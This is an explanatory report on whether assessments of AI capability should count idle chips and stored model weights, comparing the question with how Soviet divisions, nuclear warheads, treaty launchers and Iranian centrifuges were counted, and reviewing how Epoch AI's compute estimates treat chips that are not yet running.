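# Counting Idle Compute and Stored Models in Assessments of AI Capability and Threat

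## What does an AI capability assessment count?

An AI capability assessment is an estimate of what a state, company or other actor could do with artificial intelligence, now or after a stated period. Most estimates rest on the actor's computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips, and on the trained models that run on those chips. Both can be unused. A chip can sit in a warehouse until a building with enough electricity is ready, and a developer can take a model out of service and keep the files. The assessor has to decide whether to include these unused assets, and the decision can change the total substantially.

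Suppose a company has bought 100,000 AI chips. It has installed 80,000 of them, has electricity for 60,000, and is running jobs on 45,000. Any of these four numbers could be called the company's compute. A customer who wants to rent chips tonight cares about the 15,000 that have power but no job. A rival estimating what the company could train next year should include the 20,000 still in crates.

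The same spread appears for the world as a whole. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI chips, models and spending. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of these were running; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The estimate for chips not yet running therefore ranges from 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents, depending on the assumed delay, because Epoch AI had no direct count of them. Some of the chips in operation will also have had no job at any given moment.

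### Weights, checkpoints and peak capacity

Current AI models are neural networks, long calculations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. In training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on data, comparing its output with a target and adjusting them. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. One copy needs only a small fraction of the chips used in training, although serving millions of users takes a large fleet. Stored weights matter because whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it, on machines that aren't powerful enough to have trained it.

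Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each saved copy, including the final one, is called a checkpoint. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and serving models, uses the word more strictly to mean the exact model object under test, so a compressed version of the same model counts as a different checkpoint. This stricter usage is reasonable because a compressed copy may perform differently.

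Counting files can also overstate how many distinct models a developer has. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes computing a fingerprint of the contents of every checkpoint chosen for the study. In a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B, a public model with checkpoints from throughout its training, the fingerprints showed that checkpoints with different labels had identical weights. Checking the file sizes or testing that the files loaded would not have exposed the fault. An inspector who read only the labels could similarly count one of a developer's stored models more than once.

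Chips are easier to add up, provided there is a common unit. Peak capacity is the most a set of chips could do according to its specifications, whether or not the chips are switched on. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e), and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the figures used for conversion. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can do 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, come to about 470,000 H100e by that conversion.

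These are theoretical speeds, and Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. Real jobs use only part of a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, and a utilisation figure is hard to interpret unless its author defines capacity. A chip that runs day and night at 40 percent of its peak speed has a utilisation of 100 percent by time and 40 percent by speed. Idle compute means chips that exist but do no useful work, so it does not include this chip's unused 60 percent. An owner can put an idle chip to work, but cannot use a busy chip's remaining speed simply by deciding to, because software, memory and networking limit it.

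### The states of a chip and of a model

A chip passes through several states between being ordered and being scrapped. These states differ mainly in what must happen before the chip can be used.

| State of the chip | What it means | What has to happen before use |
|---|---|---|
| Working | It is running a job | Nothing, unless the owner wants it for a different job |
| Installed but idle | It has power and a network connection, and no job | Somebody gives it one |
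| Delivered without power | The owner has it, in a crate or in a dark rack | Any remaining installation, then electricity, cooling and testing |
| Broken or retired | It has failed, or the owner has taken it out of service | Repair or reinstallation, where that is possible |
| Ordered | A buyer has a contract; the chip may not exist yet | Manufacture and delivery, then installation and power |

The borders are blurry in practice. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI points out may be a server assembler with no data centre of its own. Installation then takes weeks or months more. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, but an owner who retires a chip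 because a newer one is cheaper to run still has a working chip.

Some working chips could also be reassigned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. OpenAI could in principle have moved some of the inference compute to training, though its service would have gotten worse. An assessment that counts only a developer's research chips and idle chips will therefore underestimate how much compute the developer could use for a single project.

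How much compute to count for a developer depends partly on who controls it. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute that Epoch AI estimates at up to roughly a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may be unable to redirect those chips to research, so it is debatable whether they belong in its total.

For a model the states describe who has access to it:

- Public: people outside the developer can use it, through a service or by downloading the weights. A model of the downloadable kind is an open-weight model.
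- Internal only: the developer's staff run it and nobody else can.
- Suspended: the developer has stopped access for now and may resume it.
- Withdrawn: the developer has ended access for good, usually without destroying the weights.
- Never released: the developer finished training and kept the model back, or simply moved on to a better one.
- Deleted: no copy of the weights remains.

Most of these labels don't specify whether anyone is running the model. A model is dormant if somebody keeps its weights but nobody runs it. A suspended or withdrawn model is often dormant, but staff may still use a model that customers can no longer reach. An open-weight model cannot really be withdrawn, because the developer can take down its own page but cannot remove other people's copies. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that every copy of a deleted model is gone. One remedy in *Mechanisms to Verify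 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is to confine a model's weights to a few physical sites from the start, under very strong security. This helps only if the developer does it before any copy gets out.

Chips and stored models also add up differently. It makes sense to sum chips, because each one adds computing capacity. A second copy of the same weights adds almost nothing, and a stored model does nothing until there are chips to run it. For stored models, it is useful to know whether any of them can do something that the models already running cannot.

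### Stock and work done

People use "compute" for both a stock of chips and the computing work those chips do over a period, so the two are easy to confuse. The stock is like a power station's capacity, and the work is like the electricity the station generates in a year.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives a formula that connects the two. The work in a training run, C, is

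C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation, as a share of peak speed. The unit of C is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With H at 989 trillion FLOP per second, the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and U at 50 percent, the work comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

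An idle chip adds nothing to C, however fast it is. But the formula can also show how long a fleet would take to reach a given C. Under the EU's AI Act, extra duties can apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same peak speed and utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 23 days. Even if a fleet of that size has been idle all year, its owner could train a model in the Act's highest class in about that time, provided that power, data and staff are ready.

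A fleet of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight months, and one of 100,000 would need a little over two days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers these two sizes as possible cut-offs for which data centres inspectors should watch, but says nobody can yet settle the choice.

A model's weights preserve the results of training even when the chips are being used for something else. Switching the model off does not reduce the computation that went into it, so that computation still counts in any later estimate of what the model's owner could do.

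### Capability and intent

Capability is what an actor could do if it decided to, and intent is what it has decided, or will probably decide, to do. Chips and weights are decent evidence of capability but poor evidence of intent, because a hall of idle servers looks much the same whether the owner is waiting for a grid connection, has lost a customer or is holding them in reserve. A developer that withdraws a model and promises never to run it again has declared an intent, but its capability does not change unless it destroys every copy of the weights.

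A judgement about threat needs to consider both capability and intent. Someone who looks at capability alone will find nearly every large owner of chips alarming. Intent alone is not enough either, because intentions can change much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

Two further terms help to place idle assets, which fall between what an actor can do today and what it could do later. Restoration time is the time from the decision to use an idle asset until it works at the assumed level. It includes installing a crated chip or finding enough free chips to run a stored model. It also includes internal delays, such as waiting for a committee to approve loading the weights. Warning time is the time from the first detectable sign of restoration until the capability is usable. It can be far shorter than restoration time, because an owner may prepare for months without any outsider noticing.

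### Four uses, four periods

People make these assessments for at least four purposes, and each purpose brings its own period with it.

The oldest use of capability assessments is to compare states. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15 percent. The paper counts machines by location but warns that this does not settle who uses them, since customers can rent many of them from abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures instead define "China" as companies based in mainland China, wherever their chips are. The figures leave out foreign chips that Chinese firms rent and put smuggled chips in a separate estimate. Which count is better depends on how far ahead the analyst is looking. In a crisis lasting weeks, a government could probably take over chips on its own soil, while rented capacity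 abroad could become unavailable overnight. Over several years, the ability to buy, power and replace chips matters more than where today's chips are, and most chips that now lack electricity will have it.

An assessment of the risk from one developer's models covers weeks or months, roughly the time until the next review. It counts models first, including those that only staff can run, and then the chips the developer can actually use, which may be far fewer than its parent company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, while its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million (the median estimate, with a plausible range from 1 million to 2.5 million). Google rents out much of the rest or needs it for other products. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore counts only what a laboratory rents or uses.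 That seems right for an assessment of the next month, but it may be too strict for one of the next year, because a parent company can reallocate its chips.

A legal threshold is mostly based on computation already done. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the cumulative computation that went into a model or, if training is still under way, the total its developer expects to use. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation behind all 100. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments that only taught the staff something. It allows the final estimate to be off by 30 percent. The total doesn't depend on whether the developer has other chips sitting idle or whether the finished model is running.

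This makes the rule fairly easy to apply, but it also makes the number a proxy for capability. The law allows for this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing what the model can and cannot do.

Forecasts reach furthest into the future, so chips in storage matter less to them than chips that are on order or not yet ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI offers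 this as an illustration and doubts that the growth can last without an extraordinary rise in spending. A three-month delay between a chip's sale and its operation hardly affects a forecast of changes this large, but it removes a fifth of the total from an estimate of what the world's chips could have done in the first week of 2026.

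## How have stored weapons and reserve forces been counted?

Military analysts had to value idle assets long before anyone had large stocks of AI chips. Armies keep divisions that have officers and tanks but few soldiers, nuclear states keep warheads in bunkers, and an arms agreement may allow machines to be kept in a sealed hall instead of destroyed. Analysts argued at length about the value of such assets in the Soviet army, the nuclear arsenals and Iran's enrichment plants, and in each case the choice of counting rule changed the answer by close to a factor of two.

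### Soviet divisions

Planners usually compare armies by counting divisions. A Western division in the Cold War had about 15,000 troops plus some civilian support, according to the National Academies. Through the 1950s, Western intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions. According to the CIA's published history of its work on the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, they also expected another 125 within 30 days of mobilisation, when the army would call up reservists and bring units to wartime strength.

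Some people in NATO doubted the figure early on. According to records summarised by the National Security Archive, the French representative, A. Parodi, had trouble seeing how a country that had suffered so much destruction, and whose industry had only recently revived, could make such an effort. The figure lasted anyway. Analysts had built it from captured documents, defectors and scraps of other reporting, and they had little opportunity to check whether many of the units known in Stalin's time still existed. A division, once listed, tended to stay on the list and count as one division, regardless of how many troops and weapons it had.

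By 1962 the official US estimate separated the Soviet Union's combat-ready divisions, about 80, from another 65 that needed substantial reinforcement before they could fight. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought even this estimate was far too high. In a letter to the director of the CIA (US Department of Defense, 1963), he applied two tests that did not rely on spying.

One test used manpower. The United States got 16 divisions from an army of nearly a million, or about one for every 60,000 soldiers, while under the estimate the Soviet Union got 80 combat-ready divisions from two million, or one for every 25,000. The other test used money. Equipping 22 American divisions cost $3.3 billion a year, so 100 divisions at the same standard would cost $15 billion, and McNamara found it difficult to see how the Soviet Union could be spending more than a third of that. The studies by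 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed that the Soviet Union had that many divisions and that they met the American standard. The tests showed that both assumptions were unlikely to be true together, but could not show which number was wrong.

A joint team from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then started over, under instructions to discard all past positions. It went through the Soviet army division by division. Satellite photographs, though still coarse, showed whether a division-sized unit existed. Secret Soviet papers that Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy had photographed for the West described how the army maintained its units in peacetime and planned to fill them out for war.

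| Estimate | Divisions in existence | After 30 days of mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | 175 active | 125 more |
| 1962 | 80 combat-ready, 65 needing substantial reinforcement | About 100 combat-ready, 125 less prepared |
| 1963 recount | 115 to 135, of which 22 to 45 were cadre divisions | No basis for the 125 extra divisions |

A cadre division has few troops, and reservists have to fill it before it can join a later stage of a war. Without the cadre divisions, between 70 and 113 divisions remain, depending on how the ends of the two ranges are paired. The team acknowledged that the full total might be as low as 100 or as high as 150.

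The recount still left the Soviet army larger than NATO's ground forces in many respects, and it did little to settle how much equipment the army had in store. According to a follow-up report in 1965, the problem was that many kinds of plant could make land weapons and an army could easily store them in a variety of ways. Even Penkovskiy, who had access to the top of the defence ministry, had no inventory figures. The CIA (1969) later counted at least 157 divisions, but the Soviet Union was also raising new divisions opposite China around that time, so the higher count does not show that the old estimate was right.

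### Readiness and the balance with NATO

NATO sorted divisions into three readiness categories. A category 1 division could move to its assigned place after a short mobilisation, perhaps only a few days. Divisions in categories 2 and 3 lacked part of their manpower, kept most of their weapons in storage, exercised little and often did other jobs. Counting only category 1 leaves roughly 50 Warsaw Pact divisions and 36 NATO divisions, according to the National Academies account, which is much less frightening than 175 plus 125.

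The categories described borderline units poorly. CIA's *Peacetime Posture of Warsaw Pact Ground Force Divisions* (1972) found important defects in NATO's system. CIA's *The Readiness of Soviet Ground Forces* (1982) sorted units simply into "ready" and "not ready", but the "ready" label did not show how fully a unit was manned. It included 42 divisions at reduced strength, some with 70 to 85 percent of their wartime personnel and others with only 55 to 70 percent. At an average of 70 percent, those 42 divisions would have had as many soldiers as about 29 full ones.

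The same study gives a reason for the uneven readiness. The Soviet army kept a well-prepared force in Eastern Europe partly because there was no Soviet population there to mobilise. An army can leave a unit half empty if the soldiers needed to fill it live nearby, but has to keep it full if reinforcements would take weeks to arrive. Two divisions with the same share of their positions filled could therefore need very different amounts of time to get ready.

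Equipment levels were also hard to interpret. *Soviet Capabilities to Reinforce in Central Europe* (1968), a joint study by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that Soviet planners intended tank and motorised rifle divisions to function with substantially lower levels of equipment. A satellite photograph of a thinly equipped division's vehicle park therefore could not show whether the division was below strength or equipped as planned.

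All this changed the balance with NATO, though not equally on every measure. The CIA (1976) gave these figures for Central Europe:

| Forces in Central Europe, 1976 | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 25 | 58 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Ground troops | 790,000 | 950,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Tanks | 9,000 | 18,400 | 2.0 to 1 |

NATO had about 31,600 soldiers per division and the Warsaw Pact about 16,400, but a count of divisions treats these as equal. The CIA (1977) tried to correct for this by weighting divisions by their equipment. It used scores for each kind of equipment that seemed to reflect firepower, survivability and mobility, set the Soviet T-55 tank at 1.0, and converted the totals into standard divisions. The ratio of Pact to NATO divisions fell from 2.24 to 1.92 with American weights and to 1.86 with Soviet ones. It is reassuring that the two sides' methods nearly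 agreed, but weighting lowered the ratio by only about a sixth, and most of the Pact's remaining advantage reflected a real advantage in tanks.

Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, had made a stronger claim. He described the work of the Pentagon's systems analysts in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), written with K. Wayne Smith, and again in an American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. His interviewer summarized the study as finding approximate parity in men under arms, tanks and guns. Enthoven blamed the old picture partly on the military's habit of counting units and "not counting actual things". The CIA's figures for 1976 support him on soldiers but clearly not on tanks. His analysis came from the previous decade and may have covered a different area, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But parity held for some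 assets and not for others, so an assessor could have chosen a measure to support either conclusion.

Counts also depend on the date they describe. The 1976 figures cover forces already in place, but the Joint Chiefs' studies that McNamara criticised had credited the Soviet Union with 132 divisions in Eastern Europe 90 days after mobilisation began. In 1969 the CIA counted 31 Soviet divisions stationed there, all combat-ready. Whether roughly a hundred more could arrive in three months depended on railways, trucks, fuel and repair crews. According to the CIA's history, the agency in 1969 still called these support services the most significant gap in its understanding of the Soviet army.

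*The Military Balance* (1979), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that more than one director of the agency asked in exasperation, "What does all that divisions stuff mean?"

### Warheads in storage

Nuclear inventories are better organised because they count warheads in different states separately, so readers can choose the total that suits their question. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases. Reserve warheads belong to the military stockpile but are in storage. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled, although most are still fairly intact. The world column below comes from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), of the Federation of American Scientists, and the US column from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Governments keep the exact numbers secret, so every entry is an estimate.

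| Warheads, 2026 | World | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Reserve | 5,833 | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Retired | 2,442 | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 12,187 | 5,042 | 5,420 |

The United States thus has 1,770, 3,700 or 5,042 warheads, depending on what is counted. Even 1,770 is too high for an attack tonight, because crews keep only part of the deployed force ready for use at short notice. About 2,100 warheads worldwide are kept that ready. A count for a war that builds up over months should include the reserve, but only as many reserve warheads as the available missiles and aircraft have room to carry. Stored AI models are limited in much the same way, because they need free chips to run.

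Estimates that use these categories still differ, though only slightly given the secrecy of the subject. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same total of 9,745 warheads for the world's military stockpiles but counts 4,012 of them as deployed, a hundred more than Kristensen and colleagues. Countries' shares are also fairly similar across categories. A report in The Washington Times (2026) puts the combined US and Russian share at 86 percent of all warheads and 83 percent of stockpiled ones. Their share of deployed warheads, calculated from the table, is about 91 percent.

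Trends are more sensitive to the counting rule. SIPRI notes that the world total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and it expects that new warheads will soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled. A count that includes retired warheads therefore shows a decline, even though the number that armed forces could use is about to grow.

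### Launchers that no longer launch

Treaties need stricter counting rules than inventories do, because each side has an interest in rules that favour it. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, mainly counted launchers: missile silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers. A launcher counted, even with its missile removed, until its owner had eliminated or converted it by a procedure the treaty prescribed. Each counted launcher also added a fixed number of warheads to the total, whether or not it carried them.

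As a result, declarations under START included nuclear weapons that were not actually deployed. In July 2009, a few months before the treaty expired, the United States declared 1,188 launchers and 5,916 warheads. These totals still included empty silos that had once held Peacekeeper missiles, and the tubes of four submarines that the navy had refitted for conventional cruise missiles. In February 2011, under the successor treaty, New START, the United States declared 882 deployed launchers and 1,800 warheads. Most of the drop of about 4,000 warheads came from the new counting rules rather than from scrapping weapons. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile and, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, treated every heavy bomber as carrying one.

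START's rule was crude, but it was easy to check and hard to cheat. Because an empty silo still counted, a state gained nothing by emptying it and planning to refill it later. New START instead dealt with that risk by setting two limits. Each side could have 700 deployed launchers and bombers, and 800 in total when non-deployed ones were added, including test launchers and submarines in overhaul. The higher limit was meant to prevent breakout, in which a state with many launchers in reserve rapidly expands its forces beyond the treaty's terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives the same reason. The treaty did not limit spare missiles in the same way, presumably because a missile is little use without a tube or a silo.

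According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty also counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles towards the limit on nuclear ones. This slightly overstated the nuclear force, but inspectors did not have to tell the two kinds apart, which would have been difficult.

The most instructive dispute was over launchers that the United States had disabled. To meet the limits, it converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 tubes in all. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a specialist site, reports that technicians removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. Russia objected that the US navy could reverse these changes, and the site agrees that it apparently could.

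The United States replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible. The treaty required that the other side be able to confirm the result, and while it was in force, Russian inspectors could check that the tubes still could not launch anything. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers in February 2018. Adding the 56 tubes and the 41 converted bombers would have raised the total to 897, above the treaty's limit of 800.

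Both positions are reasonable. The American argument values a disabled launcher at zero because the launcher is monitored, while the Russian argument considers what it would be worth without monitoring. That monitoring stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts, and Washington responded by halting its own part in verification. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, judged that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with its own satellites and sensors, but would grow less sure about deployed warheads without notifications and on-site inspections. Satellite images can show a submarine's hatches but are much less useful for establishing whether there is a gas generator underneath.

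New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump called for a new treaty instead (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). A few days later Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). There is now no legal limit, and the condition behind the American argument no longer holds. By the logic of that argument, the 56 tubes should return to any estimate of what the US submarine force could carry. Congress seems to have already counted the tubes as usable capacity, since its 2025 budget law set aside $62 million to convert submarine tubes to take additional missiles, with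 no spending before March 2026.

### Iran's centrifuges

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal is the closest of the three cases to the problem of idle chips, because the stored assets were machines that do continuous work and the dispute was about time. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the rare isotope uranium-235. The same machines can make fuel for power stations, at around 4 percent uranium-235, or material for a bomb, at around 90 percent. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The agreement left 6,104 in place, all of the old IR-1 type, and allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. Iran could keep most of the others. It moved them into storage at its Natanz site, under the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and could use them to replace machines that failed.

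The US government said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. This measure left out the time needed to build the bomb itself. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, agreed that a year was about right if Iran used only the centrifuges it was still running. But the group also calculated that breakout time would fall to about seven months if Iran reinstalled the better centrifuges it had in storage.

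A simplified calculation with round numbers shows where those five months went.

1. **Material needed.** The usual benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, which means about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent.
2. **Work needed.** Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, and leaving 0.4 percent of uranium-235 in the waste, 28 kg takes about 4,700 units. The deal let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, on which much of the work had already been done. Using this first brings the requirement down to about 4,000 units.
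3. **Work per year.** An IR-1 manages roughly 0.8 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,000.
4. **Time.** Dividing 4,000 units by 4,000 units a year gives one year.

Iran also had about 1,000 centrifuges of a newer type, the IR-2m, in storage. Each can do perhaps 4 units a year, so together they could do another 4,000, as much as the five thousand running machines. If Iran broke the seals on the first day and needed three months to get the stored machines working, the IR-1s would do 1,000 units in that time. The remaining 3,000 units would be done at a rate of 8,000 a year, which takes four and a half months, for a total of seven and a half months.

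| Months until the stored IR-2m machines work | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 3 | 7.5 months |
| 6 | 9 months |
| 12 or more | 12 months |

Both estimates are consistent with the same physics. The official figure follows if the stored machines are restored too late to help, and the shorter one follows if they are restored within about three months. Any such estimate requires an assumption about restoration time, and leaving out the stored machines amounts to assuming that restoration takes a year or more.

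The size of the store is a poor guide to its importance. Iran also had about 12,000 IR-1s in storage, which could do 9,600 units a year, more than twice as much as the IR-2m machines. But 12,000 centrifuges need a lot of pipework and wiring, which the deal also required Iran to remove. If restoring them took nine months, breakout would take about ten months, which is about two months less than a year. The smaller store of IR-2m machines, which could be restored faster, would shorten the year by more than twice as much.

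Defenders of the official estimate reasonably replied that centrifuges break easily, that Iran's technicians had struggled to keep even installed machines running well, and that inspectors would notice the broken seals almost at once. The last point, about warning time, is strong. Iran might have needed seven months instead of twelve, but other governments would have known for nearly all of that time, which is arguably less dangerous than three months of secret work.

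The deal was never tested in the way its critics had in mind, because the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran exceeded the limits openly and in stages from 2019. Events at Fordow, an underground site, do bear on restoration time. The agreement had left 1,044 IR-1s in place there but prohibited Iran from using them to enrich uranium. In November 2019 Iran resumed enrichment there within days of announcing that it would. Though the machines had been idle for almost four years, they still had their pipes and power, which seems to have mattered far more than the length of the pause.

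### Rules that carry over, and where AI differs

Neither counting an asset in full nor counting it as zero has worked when its owner has disabled it but could repair it. START kept counting such assets in full, which filled the American total with empty silos. Counting them as zero works only while an outsider can check them, and New START's inspections ended while the submarines stayed in service. The Iranian case suggests that it is better to leave a disabled asset out of today's estimate but include it in any estimate covering a period longer than the time needed to restore it. If inspections end, the assessor should assume that restoration may already have begun. An agreement to limit AI would need a rule of this kind for sealed or unplugged chips.

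The Soviet case shows that every readiness total should come with a date and an account of what each unit lacks. "Forty-two divisions at 55 to 85 percent of their personnel" is more useful than "42 ready divisions." McNamara's tests are also worth copying. Anyone who claims that an actor has a very large working force should be able to say who runs it and how the actor pays for it. A similar claim about AI chips should also account for electricity.

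Overcounting does harm that cautious analysts tend to overlook. McNamara complained that inflated estimates made NATO governments and many Americans despair of ever having adequate non-nuclear forces, so they saw little point in building them. Enthoven, who called the Russians extremely dangerous, told American Heritage that the overestimates also gave Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, more power to intimidate. Enthoven had defended this analysis for twenty years, so he is hardly a neutral witness, and his reading of Khrushchev is speculation. The effect on NATO's planning is better supported, since McNamara complained of it at the time.

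A government that counts too little may get seven months' notice when it planned on a year, and that may not be enough time for sanctions or diplomacy to work. McNamara dealt with this uncertainty cheaply by approving an extra Minuteman missile factory that the Pentagon expected never to use, in case the Soviet force turned out much larger than estimated. Enthoven argued that the factory cost far less than building missiles against a threat that might not appear. The factory was also an idle asset, so a Soviet analyst would have had to decide how to count it.

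The comparison with AI is useful for chips and much weaker for models. A warhead or a centrifuge is in one place, so inspectors can use a seal or a camera to confirm where it is. Model weights are files that can be copied, and an inspector who seals one copy learns nothing about the others. The American argument about submarine tubes, that a disabled item counts as zero while someone watches it, therefore has no real equivalent for a model unless there was never a second copy. A cadre division also comes back worse than a full one because its reservists are out of practice, whereas a stored model runs exactly as it did when its developer saved it, although newer models may have overtaken it by then.

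Chips, unlike weights, age as military hardware does, but much faster. A reserve tank could stay useful for decades, while AI chips last only a few years. If the world's compute kept tripling annually, as Epoch AI estimates it roughly did in 2025, a warehouse of chips would fall to a ninth of its original share of the total in two years. After a few years, stored chips therefore matter little in comparisons between states. But their shrinking share does not change how long they take to reach a fixed threshold. If the 10,000 H100s that could reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days still work in 2030, they will take the same time then.

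## Do current estimates of AI compute include idle chips?

Most of the main public estimates of AI compute include idle chips, because none is a direct count of running chips. Analysts count what chipmakers have sold, what data centres could do at full speed or what developers rent, and an idle chip can add to all of these totals. Estimates differ in how they treat crated chips, worn-out chips and chips rented abroad, and the differences are large enough to change comparisons between companies and between countries.

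### Chips sold

The broadest estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the largest chip designers. Epoch AI tries to count each chip as soon as the designer has delivered it and it is ready to install, whether or not it is online yet. The database does not subtract chips that owners later retire.

Chipmakers rarely publish exact deliveries, so Epoch AI has to infer most of them. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it splits quarterly AI chip revenue between chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The count depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI puts the revenue from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at about $126 billion, enough to buy 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive has given totals of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell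 chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million, which is close for Hopper and roughly 15 percent low for Blackwell.

A method that starts from revenue cannot distinguish idle chips from chips in use, because the revenue is the same whether a chip goes straight into a data centre or waits six months for electricity. The method also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, which are also idle.

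The size of the overcount depends on how fast sales grow. Epoch AI's overview *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grew steadily at that rate and chips started running half a quarter to two quarters after they were sold, as Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia chips, 11 to 37 percent of all the computing power ever sold would not be running yet. Chips more than three years old would make up only about 6 percent of the total, so ignoring retirements has little effect on the estimate at present.

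That would change if growth slowed. If the stock grew 1.5-fold a year, the share less than three months old would halve to about 10 percent, and about 30 percent would be more than three years old. Retired chips could then inflate the total more than chips still in crates do.

### Chips by owner, user and place

Epoch AI also sorts chips by owner, user and location. The sources and the treatment of idle chips differ for each.

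| What Epoch AI estimates | Chips waiting for installation or power | Powered chips without a job | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner | Mostly included | Included | Count for the cloud company |
| Chips by developer | Mostly excluded | Included | Count for the developer |
| Chips by country | Included | Included | Count where the chips are |
| Known data centres | Excluded from operating capacity | Included | Count where the building is |

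The owner figures are mostly based on the sales data, but for some buyers, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the data centre's operating capacity instead. Two companies in the same chart can therefore have slightly different counting rules, and xAI's total leaves out any chips not yet installed.

Epoch AI bases its developer estimates on electricity where it can. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI spreads this power over the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay, and gets about 1.74 million H100e. This figure should exclude crated chips, which need no power, but it includes powered chips that have no job. As a check, Epoch AI also used OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and got a similar figure of 1.64 million. A customer with a long contract pays for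 idle hours as well, so both methods estimate the compute available for use, not how busy the chips are.

Mixing these counting rules can produce misleading shares. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers it covers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, mostly in installed chips. Epoch AI thought 12 to 16 million H100e were running, so the five developers' share was between 38 and 51 percent. That range is a better measure of how concentrated working AI compute was than their 31 percent share of the 20 million H100e sold by then, because the sales total includes chips that were still on their way.

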